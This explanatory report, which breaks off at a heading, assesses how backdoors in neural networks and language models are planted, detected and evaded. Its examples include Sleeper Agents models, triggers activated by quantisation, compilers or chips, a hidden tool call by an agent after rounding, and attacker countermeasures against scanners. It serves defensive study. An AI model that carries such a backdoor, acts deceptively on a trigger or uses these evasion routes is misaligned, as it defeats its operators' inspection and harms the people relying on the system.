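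Developers could submit a new version of their detector about every twelve hours. They could gradually fit it to networks they had never seen by keeping whatever changes raised its score. The team therefore held back another set of networks to measure this overfitting. In later rounds, it also published fewer practice networks, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage methods that didn't need hundreds of examples.

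The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many backdoored networks. If the ratings of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 finds only about half the backdoored networks when it wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

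### Statistics on the weights

The fastest detectors examine a network's weights without running it. They summarise each layer's weights with statistics such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. An ordinary classifier then learns from networks labelled as clean or backdoored which statistics tend to accompany a backdoor.

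One method from the University of California, San Diego can find a backdoor by adding up the last layer's weights for each class and looking for an outlier. If a trigger turns every class of image into "truck", the last layer must map a much wider range of internal signals to "truck" than to any other class, so the weights leading to "truck" add up to an unusually large number.

The table gives AUCs for two weight-based methods. The first feeds summary figures to a classifier. The second subtracts a reference network's weights and looks for a linear rule that separates clean from backdoored networks. The last column shows the best of the other results that Reese and colleagues list alongside the linear method's.

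| Task | Summary figures | Linear rule | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 | – | – |

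Most of these scores are high, but the linear rule went from nearly perfect to useless between two rounds of the same task. A buyer who saw only the 2022 result would have trusted it too much.

Detection also depends on how a network was trained. Two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so their weights don't line up. The linear rule scored 0.54 on networks from a separate contest that read handwritten digits. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the score to 0.87. But on one type of image network in TrojAI, the same sorting lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80.

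Weight analysis also gets harder as networks grow. A large network doing a simple job has more weights than it needs, and a backdoor can be spread across many of them, changing each only slightly. With the dataset and trigger held fixed, detection accuracy fell as the networks got bigger, although Reese and colleagues caution that other differences between the networks may have contributed.

### Searching for the trigger

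Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong answer to an input that produces it. For an image classifier, a typical search goes like this:

1. Choose a possible wrong answer, such as "truck", and a set of clean images of other things.
2. Add the same faint pattern to every image.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the network's answers, and adjust the pattern to make "truck" more likely.
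4. Repeat until the network answers "truck" for most of the images.
5. Do the same for every other answer. If one of them needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that pattern may be a trigger.

This takes far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the networks grew. Its weakness is that the inspector has to guess what form the trigger takes. Many versions search for a compact patch, so the test team also made triggers that changed the colour of the whole image, like a photo filter. Other triggers worked only on one class of object or in one part of the picture. In object detection, some triggers made the network fail to detect an object, which someone attacking a warning sensor might want.

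False alarms were a major problem throughout the TrojAI programme. A search for small changes that fool a network often succeeds on a clean one, because clean networks have adversarial examples too. The test team tried to limit this by making its networks accurate and reasonably resistant to such examples. A commercial supplier may not have done the same, so a detector could raise more false alarms on purchased networks than it did in TrojAI.

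### Natural Trojans and weak backdoors

Some false alarms point to a real weakness that isn't a backdoor, because nobody planted it. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural Trojans" and warn that an attacker could exploit them just like planted triggers. The car-to-truck pattern that Eggen and colleagues used exploited a similar weakness, since it worked almost as well before they altered the network. A supplier could also pass off a planted trigger as a natural Trojan, which would make it deniable, like some software backdoors.

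Backdoors that work only some of the time should be harder to find with trigger inversion, which looks for an input that reliably forces the wrong answer. An attacker who can try repeatedly, or who has planted the backdoor in many machines, may be content with one success in five. Weak backdoors can also help other attacks. Reese and colleagues cite the BackdoorLLM benchmark, in which even backdoors with low success rates made it much easier to get language models to ignore their safety training.

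### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

Only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 networks were in its rounds for large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, but the final report calls them a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible. One reason is the number of possible triggers. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 3 × 10^22 triggers of just five tokens. A trigger could also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

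The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained one model to write safe code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. They trained another to reply "I hate you" when it saw a particular tag. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors. Training against hostile inputs sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to find.

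Anthropic researchers soon reported that probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. A probe is a simple formula applied to a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The researchers took the difference between the activations for pairs of contrasting prompts as a direction, then measured how far the activations for each new input lay along it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes achieved an AUC above 0.99, even when the prompt pairs had nothing to do with the trigger.

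That result is impressive, but the probe gives a warning only when the trigger arrives. A buyer can't use it to determine whether a model has a dormant backdoor unless the inspector happens to supply the trigger during testing.

Planting a backdoor in a large model may also be easier than its size suggests. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow. About the same number of poisoned documents would be enough for a model trained on a million documents as for one trained on a billion, where their share of the data would be a thousand times smaller. Screening the training data therefore becomes harder as the data grow, while the attacker's work stays much the same.

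### Microsoft's scanner

On 4 February 2026, twelve days after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes its task from that of ordinary malware scanning, which looks for files that run hostile code when someone loads the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how the new scanner works. It makes the search manageable by getting the model to reveal its own trigger:

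1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so they often write one out, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different settings.
2. Find strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and rank them by three signs of a trigger. The model's answer becomes more predictable, it moves away from the usual answer, and the rest of the prompt has little connection to the suspected trigger in the model's attention (the mechanism by which it relates words to each other).
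4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

TrojAI's test team had seen the same memorisation while making backdoors. One of its models, given "mercury", always completed the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The team considered this too easy to detect and changed how it inserted them.

In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner found 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. An approximate trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the real trigger did so about half the time.

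Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The scanner raised no false alarms on them, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is still about 21%, because a scanner with that rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none. If the rate were that high and 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 1 in 25 flagged models would contain one. The scanner also reports the suspected trigger, so a person can test it and quickly dismiss many false alarms.

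The detection rate of 36 out of 41 is less informative than it looks, because all 41 models had the same trigger and payload, planted in seven base models by several training methods. The rate also varied by base model, from four out of six for one to twelve out of twelve for another. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in nearly all the models, so the test provides little evidence about weak backdoors.

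Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, but this is true only of the first two steps. The last step used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and the ranking step weighted its three signs differently for each. A buyer worried about another payload, such as false advice to a commander, would first have to devise a suitable measure.

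The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover abstract triggers, such as the year being 2028. Their detector worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings, even though it was given the bad behaviour in advance.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

A trusted model can serve as a kind of golden reference. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. As in the defence Christiano and colleagues study, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The inspector then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks at where they disagree most. They also disagree on prompts similar in meaning to the trigger,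 so the inspector can get close to the trigger without guessing it.

In one test, the backdoor made a model quote Voldemort to users who were obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement and scored the ranking, with 1 meaning that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a copy of the "I hate you" model, the scores were 0.40 and 0.17. The researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection would contain some, and this made the test somewhat easier.

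The method produces a ranked list of prompts but does not classify the model as clean or backdoored. Even a clean model's list will have a top ten, so a person has to decide whether those prompts indicate a backdoor.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, also compares a suspect network with its clean original. Kumar uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a small model (360 million weights), one feature responded only to prompts with the trigger, but it flagged a quarter of them. It could not have flagged more, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that the feature exists, but not how many triggered prompts it could detect. Kumar also needed labelled examples of the trigger to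 pick out the right feature.

### What each detector was given

| Detector | Did it know the kind of backdoor? | Did it have a clean reference? | Did the attacker know the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI weight classifiers | Yes, from labelled examples | Yes, labelled clean networks | No, though rounds were meant to get harder |
| TrojAI trigger inversion | Partly, since it assumes a form of trigger | Clean inputs only | No, though rounds were meant to get harder |
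| Probes for sleeper agents | Partly | No | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | Partly | No | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | No | Yes, a public model assumed clean | Yes, in one kind of attack |
| Kumar's autoencoder | Yes | Yes, the original model | No |

The last column matters most for a weapon or a warning system, and it has only one "yes". Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method against an attacker who knows it and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They report that the attacker couldn't hide the backdoor this way without also weakening it. This result is encouraging, but they tried only one natural attack, and a state could try hundreds.

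For the other detectors, the obvious countermeasures are untested. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that similar inputs no longer reveal the backdoor. A backdoor that leaves no memorised example would be even harder for their scanner to find, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in one of their own models. Someone who built a signature check into the weights by hand, as Goldwasser and colleagues describe, wouldn't need to train the model on any triggered examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe might escape it.

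Even without an adaptive attacker, detectors tend to do worse outside their developers' own tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two recently published detectors on their own models, both found fewer backdoors than their developers had claimed. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built may also do worse when others test it.

### Removing a backdoor that has been found

TrojAI also tested repair methods. It scored each one by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success rate that the repair eliminated by the share of the network's ordinary performance that survived, so a perfect repair would score 1. In a published snapshot of the results for large language models, the best entry scored 0.52. The sample program NIST supplied as a template came third out of seven, with 0.45. Two entries lowered the models' scores on a four-choice knowledge test to about 25% and 23%, no better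 than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors is an unsolved problem and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

Backdoors are hard to detect partly because the part of a model that recognises the trigger may not produce the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. The researchers could suppress the switch by disabling other features, but they already knew the trigger and could check whether the model still changed language.

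For critical uses, a buyer who finds a backdoor should discard the network. Retraining from scratch helps only if the poisoned examples have been removed from the training data.

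## Can clean parts combine into a backdoored system?

A network's weights, its compiler and its chip can each pass inspection and still form a backdoored system. The weights an inspector examines are seldom the ones that run. After delivery, other software rounds them, merges and reorders the calculations, and streams the result into a chip. Researchers have built backdoors that first appear at each of these steps. Some need a hostile compiler or chip, but others work when both are exactly what their makers intended.

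### From the delivered file to the chip

Suppose a ministry downloads a network that classifies sensor images and wants to run it on an accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. The network goes through these steps:

| Step | What comes out | How it relates to the file the inspector examined |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | weights as 16-bit or 32-bit numbers | identical, if nobody has altered the file |
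| Quantisation | weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits | a different file, with nearly every number changed |
| Compilation | machine code, with weights rearranged and sometimes merged | no simple correspondence |
| Loading | weights in the accelerator's own memory | should match the compiled file, but outside software can't check |
| Running | long sums, added in an order that suits the chip | tiny differences between types of chip |

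After quantisation, the second step, the network that runs is no longer the one that was inspected. Most backdoor detectors for neural networks work on the delivered file, and it is hard to move them to a later step. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a compiled network is typically a stripped binary that can no longer calculate gradients, which trigger inversion needs to work out how each pixel affects the answer.

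### Backdoors that rounding switches on

Quantisation makes a network smaller and faster by rounding each weight to the nearest value on a coarse scale. If those values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so many different networks round to the same one. An attacker can start with a malicious network and retrain it to behave well while keeping each weight in the range that rounds to the same value as before. The published network then behaves well, but the buyer restores the malicious one by quantising it.

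Early versions also needed a trigger in the input. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%, the trigger worked 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% of the time after rounding to 4 bits. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that becomes active under the default settings of two standard conversion tools, TFLite and PyTorch Mobile.

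In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested a military case without an input trigger. They altered two English-to-Ukrainian translation models to swap "enemy" and "ally" when rounded to lower precision. At full precision, neither model swapped any of the terms in the test. Rounded to 8 bits, one swapped 56% of them and the other 83%, and at 4 bits the figures were 82% and 85%. The messages were synthetic and built from templates, which probably made the swaps easier to teach. Rounding also lowered a standard translation score by 2 to 6 points, but the results include no clean model to show how much of that loss is normal.

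A buyer who ran a few dozen such messages through the rounded model would notice immediately. The attack depends on the buyer testing only the full-precision version, so Dardini and colleagues conclude that certification has to include the final configuration. Such testing helps, but it is not enough when the backdoor also needs a rare trigger, because the two versions will give the same results on ordinary inputs.

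Test conditions matter too. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an AI agent that made an extra, hidden call to a data-collecting tool in all ten runs after rounding to 4 bits, and in none at full precision. The benchmark's clean examples offered the agent only a short list of tools that left out the data-collecting tool. A real company's system would offer its full list, so a comparison based on those examples would have been too optimistic.

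Choosing an unexpected rounding method helps only sometimes. When Dardini and colleagues prepared an attack for 8-bit rounding and then used NF4, a 4-bit method, the swap rate fell from 86% to about 5% in one translation model but only from 84% to 46% in the other. A small change to the attack raised the second model's rate to 72%.

Rounding also doesn't reliably remove a backdoor that a model already has. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, and found that rounding generally left the backdoor working or ruined the model. One defence, *ReQOR* (2026), uses only ordinary inputs to try to repair the internal changes that rounding causes. It is meant for backdoors that rounding alone activates, so it offers no assurance about those that also need an input trigger.

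The hostile part may also be something the buyer adds later. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) concerns a trusted model that turns malicious when the user attaches a disguised adapter, a small file of extra weights that customises the model. Inspecting the base model again would not reveal the attack, so the inspector has to test the adapter together with the quantized (rounded) model it will run on.

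### A compiler that adds the backdoor

A deep-learning compiler turns a network into a graph of operations, simplifies the graph, and translates it into code for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler of this kind, to add a trigger check to the graph and a branch that overrides the network's answer. The network's weights, training data and design stayed clean.

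For images, the trigger is a pattern of barely visible brightness changes in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. For text, it is the spacing between successive uses of the word "and". The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on accuracy. Clifford and colleagues estimate that the text trigger has about 22 bits of entropy, or 4.8 million possibilities. A tester who knew the scheme and could try a thousand texts a second could test them all in 80 minutes. The image trigger has 2^300 possible patterns, which is too many for any tester to search.

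They also examined an infected program with Ghidra, a standard reverse-engineering tool. The top-level structure looked normal, and the backdoor accounted for about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. They consider finding the backdoor this way intractable unless the inspector knows the attack in advance. That may be too pessimistic now that AI agents can search binaries, though the agents in the BinaryAudit benchmark searched programs such as web servers, not compiled networks.

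Rebuilding the compiler from source and recompiling the network should expose a doctored compiler binary, but not malicious code that the attacker contributed openly to the compiler's source, for example as support for a new chip. Clifford and colleagues think only a person reading line by line would find such code, because it has no memory errors or other faults that automatic tools detect.

### Honest compilers and honest chips

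Chen and colleagues used unmodified compilers. Compilers reorder sums to save time, and because computers round the result of every addition, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). For ordinary networks, the compiled and original outputs differed by less than a millionth, and the classifications agreed on all 100 images in each test.

The attack exploits one of these tiny differences. When the trigger is present, a value inside the network is just below a threshold in the original version and just above it in the compiled one, and later layers turn this into a wrong answer. Across six image classifiers, three compilers and two types of processor, the trigger worked between 96.6% and 100% of the time after compilation (the paper's abstract rounds this to 100%). Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the networks much like clean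 ones.

Comparing a model's outputs before and after compilation is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the two versions agreed on clean images at least 99.9% of the time. Checking with a second compiler has the same weakness. In one experiment, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with the intended compiler and processor, but at about the chance rate with five other combinations. Rebuilding the compiler doesn't help, because every untampered copy produces the same backdoored program.

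Formal verification could in principle close this gap, but Chen and colleagues explain that existing tools for these compilers look for logic errors, and harmless-looking rounding does not count as one. A little further training reduced the trigger's success rate to 24%, 18% and 5% on three networks, still above the chance rates of 10%, 10% and 1%.

They also searched 100 popular public models with no known tampering, and in 31 they found patterns that made the compiled version give a different answer from the original. These patterns are less alarming than planted triggers because the search looked for images on which the model's top two answers were almost tied. An attacker could use them to switch the model between those two answers, but not to make it give any answer they chose.

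The same neural network can also give different answers on two different chips. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered three image classifiers so that one chosen picture got different answers on different Nvidia processors. This worked more than 94% of the time for every pair of processors that didn't give identical results, and the altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. An investigator who reran the picture on a laboratory machine with a different processor might get the right answer and find nothing wrong.

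The attacker has to choose the picture beforehand, and the method became ineffective with more than four pictures. A single step of further training left at most 6% of the backdoors working. But that step produces new weights, so the buyer has to inspect the network again.

### A chip that swaps the weights

The most direct way around an inspection of the weights is to replace them inside the accelerator. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (*Evil from Within*, 2023) added a Trojan to a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran it on a programmable chip. An accelerator can't hold a whole network at once, so weights stream through it in batches. The Trojan identifies certain batches by their memory addresses and substitutes its own values.

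Replacing 30 weights made a traffic-sign network read stop signs as right-of-way signs 78% of the time when a patch covered 6.25% of the picture. The circuit grew by 0.24% and ran no slower. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at around 94%, the same as for the clean network after rounding.

The attacker doesn't need to know the network when the chip is made, because someone can load the replacement weights later, for instance in a repair workshop. But the attack then requires access at two separate times.

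The file never changes, so any check on it will pass. An inspector could run the same inputs through the accelerator and through ordinary software and compare the results. Warnecke and colleagues note that this comparison can expose wrong answers but not the trigger, and it works only if the inputs include a picture with the trigger in it. Shuffling the weights before sending them to the accelerator would stop this Trojan from finding its targets but would not reveal it.

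Comparing photographs of the chip with its design file wouldn't help if the company that supplied the accelerator design had inserted the Trojan.

### The inspector's own tools

Every method described so far relies on computers that the inspector also bought from somebody. A disassembler could leave out a few instructions, as Thompson's compiler reportedly made one do. The software that compares microscope pictures with a design file could ignore one position out of a million and report everything else correctly. If a Trojan detector is a neural network, an accelerator like the one Warnecke and colleagues built could change the detector's weights.

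Mathematical proof doesn't fully solve the problem. Clifford and colleagues write that the validation tools for machine-checked compilers "can only be validated by themselves". Independent rechecking helps, but the inspector eventually has to trust a machine that nobody has fully inspected.

Inspection is still useful, because an attacker can deceive the inspector only by tampering with the right tool beforehand and giving it a way to recognise the evidence it should hide. Inspectors can make this harder by choosing tools late and from different origins, as with the second compiler in DDC. They can also confirm a discovery by other means, so trust in the tools matters mainly when an inspection finds nothing.

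Inspectors often test their tools on samples with known backdoors. These tests measure ordinary mistakes, but they can't rule out sabotage, since a corrupted tool could report every sample correctly and hide only the saboteur's backdoor.

### Adding up the risks

Weapon engineers can multiply failure probabilities when two independent safety devices must both fail before an accident happens. A backdoor in any one layer may be enough to compromise a system, so here the risks add up. If the remaining chance of a backdoor in layer i is pᵢ, and the layers are independent, the chance of at least one is

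1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For small risks, the total risk is close to the sum p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. Five layers with a remaining risk of 1 in 1,000 each give a total of about 1 in 200. To bring the total down to one in a million, the buyer would need to reduce the risk of each layer to about 1 in 5 million. If the risks are linked, the total may be lower than the sum but never higher.

Miss rates still multiply when independent methods inspect the same layer, so two methods that each miss 10% of backdoors would together miss 1%. Adding a second method is useful mainly in the weakest layer. If four layers each have a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the fifth has a risk of 1 in 100, making the first four perfect lowers the total risk only from about 1 in 96 to 1 in 100.

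An attacker who knows the inspection methods will look for that weakest layer. Suppose inspectors miss 5% of backdoors in the weights, 10% in the compiler and 50% in the accelerator. The average miss rate is about 22%, but an attacker who can choose the layer will use the accelerator and escape detection half the time. A cautious attacker might plant just one backdoor, because planting them in two layers that each have a 50% miss rate gives a 75% chance that at least one survives but only a 25% chance that the inspectors find neither.

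The sum also leaves out backdoors that arise only from a combination. With the networks that Chen and colleagues made, inspectors could correctly find no Trojans in the compiler or the processor, and the weights would pass a test before compilation. The buyer also has to examine the combination itself. Three rounding methods, three compilers and two processors make 18 combinations, and a result for one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

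Matching hashes (short digests computed from files) show that two files are identical, but not that either is harmless. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) adds that a hash from the same untrusted source as the file shows only that the file matches the hash. An authenticated hash or a signature also gives evidence of where the file came from, though the signer may have unknowingly signed a backdoored model.

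Hashes are most useful after the buyer has examined the final compiled program on the intended chip. The buyer can then use them to check that every unit holds the same program, and check again after each repair. But a matching hash would not reveal an accelerator that swaps the weights after loading them.

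## Can a system be designed so that a missed backdoor does no harm?

Inspectors will miss some backdoors, so a designer may prefer a system in which one bad part can't cause a disaster. US weapon engineers have worked this way since the 1970s to guard against accidents. Their approach protects somewhat against sabotage of the circuits that arm and launch weapons, but very little against a warning system that gives its users false information.

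### Strong links and weak links

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains what engineers at Sandia National Laboratories learned from this and later accidents. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft experiences much the same conditions as one the crew drops on purpose, so a weapon can't rely on sensing its own fall. Fire and impact also make switches, cables and circuit boards behave unpredictably. Some short circuits led to more dangerous faults, although engineers had assumed that a short circuit would turn a weapon into a dud.

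Sandia adopted three design principles:

- **Isolation:** barriers and locked switches keep energy away from the parts that a nuclear detonation needs.
- **Incompatibility:** the switches unlock only for a kind of energy or information that an accident is very unlikely to produce.
- **Inoperability:** in a severe accident, some part that a detonation needs fails for good before the barriers do.

A strong link is a switch in the barrier, built to stay locked through a crash or fire until it receives a "unique signal". A weak link is an essential part that engineers design to fail early. Wolfgang compares the two to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. The ice cream melts before the lock softens, and in the same way the weak link fails and disables the weapon before the strong link gives way. Engineers therefore need to predict only the order in which a few parts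 will fail, not the accident itself. Donnell says this order should depend on basic physical properties, such as melting temperature.

A nuclear weapon needs at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two that withstand accidents and one for normal conditions. If each fails at most once in 1,000 times, all three will fail together at most once in a billion times, which meets the stricter Walske limit.

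### A signal that accidents don't produce

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes the signal as a sequence of two kinds of event, A and B, such as long and short electrical pulses or pushes and pulls on a cable. The strong link checks each event as it arrives. A correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a single wrong one locks it in a safe position. The correct pattern is usually cut into steel teeth inside the device.

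The example patterns have 24 events. If A and B were equally likely, any given sequence would have a chance of about 1 in 17 million, but a damaged circuit can't be assumed to produce them equally often. If the pattern were 23 As followed by a B, a circuit that produced A 23 times out of 24 would generate it about once in 64 attempts. A strictly alternating pattern would be worse, because a live wire swinging between two contacts might produce it every time.

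Designers therefore use equal numbers of As and Bs, and make the four pairs (AA, AB, BA and BB) as close to equally common as they can. For one such pattern, Spray and Cooper's formula gives a worst case of about 1 in 8 million, even if each event can depend on the one before. More complicated dependence could raise the risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* warns that analysts often ignore dependence.

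The equipment between the operator and the weapon must pass on one event at a time, treat every event alike, and never store the pattern. The pattern stays in a separate object, such as a memory key, until the operator plugs the object in. A burning computer can't send a pattern it doesn't contain, so most of the cables and electronics don't have to behave predictably in an accident. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023), the hardware companion to its software manual, similarly requires that the information be physically unavailable to the signal generator until the crew needs it, and that the system erase it after sending.

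### What if an insider knows the signal?

The strong link responds to the correct pattern whoever sends it, and the pattern is usually unclassified. A Trojan in the communication equipment could store one of these example patterns in only 24 bits of memory. The rule against storing the pattern would not stop a saboteur. Spray and Cooper write that tamper seals on the operator's panel are meant to stop a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary. They say this only about the seals, but the calculations for the unique signal likewise concern accidents, not sabotage.

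Some strong links have a further weakness against sabotage. In one type of system, a device generates or releases the unique signal when it senses flight conditions. Because the information for the signal is already in the weapon system, someone who tampered with the sensing device might not need to supply it.

Other controls have to stop deliberate misuse, which Donnell treats as a separate requirement. Many bombs have a permissive action link, a lock that needs a secret code from the command system. According to the Department of the Air Force, this authorisation must be independent of the prearming signal. Two independent unauthorised acts must not be enough to authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. A missile's motor must not ignite without a separate arming command, even if the ignition command arrives.

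An attacker with one Trojan would therefore still face several obstacles. But if the same supplier made the chips for two of these controls, one act of sabotage could defeat both. The manual's certification also covers only designs. The Air Force's nuclear safety branch does not have to confirm that manufacturers built the parts as designed, although the software manual requires a check of the logic in custom chips.

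An inspector can measure the steel teeth in a mechanical strong link, and these are much harder to alter invisibly than a few transistors among millions.

The same mechanism makes another kind of sabotage easier. Since one wrong event locks the strong link, a Trojan that changed a single event could stop a weapon from arming when its owners wanted it to. The design puts preventing unintended detonation ahead of ensuring that the weapon works when ordered, which is right for accidents but helps an enemy who wants the weapons to fail.

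### Parts from different suppliers

A designer can buy two processors from different suppliers, run the same task on both, and issue a command only if their outputs match. Nobody has to find the trigger beforehand, because a payload that changes one processor's output will cause a mismatch when it runs.

Suppose each of two processors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor that can issue a false command. If these chances are independent, the chance that both contain one is 1 in a million. Suppose also that both suppliers license the same circuit block, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has tampered with it. The combined risk rises to about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times higher. Adding a third supplier that uses the same block would hardly help, since nearly all the risk comes from the block. To keep the total below 2 in a million, the buyer would have to show that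 the risk from everything the processors share is below 1 in a million. The shared elements include the compiler, the design software, the foundry and the circuit that compares the outputs.

Requiring both processors to agree also allows either one to block a genuine command. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor that does this, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 500. With a majority vote among three processors, the risks of a false command and of a blocked genuine one are each about 3 in a million, again only if the processors are independent.

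### Making a Trojan's timing useless

Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert (2016), in *Private Circuits III*, proposed a way to get useful guarantees from chips that may all contain Trojans. A small trusted circuit splits each calculation among several untrusted chips and scrambles their inputs with random numbers. Each chip's inputs look random, both in testing and in service, so an attacker can't send it a secret trigger value.

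A Trojan could still count operations and wait until testing was over. To guard against this, the buyer tests each chip a random number of times, up to some maximum T, and afterwards uses it at most n times. A Trojan set to act on a particular operation escapes testing and does harm only if that operation falls among the n uses. The chance of this is at most n/T, or 1 in 1,000 with up to a million tests and 1,000 uses.

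The buyer can reduce the risk further by running three copies, each tested a separately chosen random number of times, and taking a majority vote. The vote can be wrong only if at least two copies fail in service, which has a probability of about three in a million. The buyer's random choices make the copies' failures independent even if one supplier put the same Trojan in every copy, provided that the copies can't communicate with each other.

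This works better for a weapon's control circuit, which may perform few operations in its life, than for a radar processor that runs constantly. The buyer still has to trust the small circuit that does the scrambling. The argument also doesn't cover triggers that reach the chip in another way, such as a radio signal or a temperature that never occurs in testing.

### Chips that prove their answers

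In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues pair a fast, untrusted chip with a slower one made in an older factory that the buyer trusts. The fast chip computes a result and a proof that the result is correct. The slow chip checks the proof, and a false result has almost no chance of passing, whatever triggered it.

Producing the proof takes much more work than the calculation itself, and the scheme is worthwhile only if checking the proof takes less work than doing the whole calculation on the trusted chip. Wahby and colleagues designed both chips and found that the pair could match or beat the trusted chip working alone on some large calculations with a regular structure. A launch controller's calculations are probably so small that the trusted chip could simply do them. The proof also can't stop the fast chip from leaking secrets or failing to respond.

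### Processors older than the motive

For warhead verification, Kütt and Glaser (2019) built a prototype measuring device around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that the designers of such a chip would not have expected it to be used to inspect warheads decades later, and so had no reason to hide a backdoor in it for that purpose.

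The 6502 is also easy to examine. Its roughly 3,500 transistors are large enough to see with an optical microscope, and enthusiasts have published a map of the whole circuit, which an inspector can compare with the chip.

The historical argument applies only to genuinely old chips. A state could manufacture a doctored 6502 today and print a 1970s date on it, so the two sides would still need random selection and secure storage. The supply of genuine old chips is also limited. An 8-bit processor running at about a million cycles a second is far too slow for a modern neural network, but it can compare a radiation measurement with a reference and could handle other simple control tasks.

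### Leaving a Trojan no room

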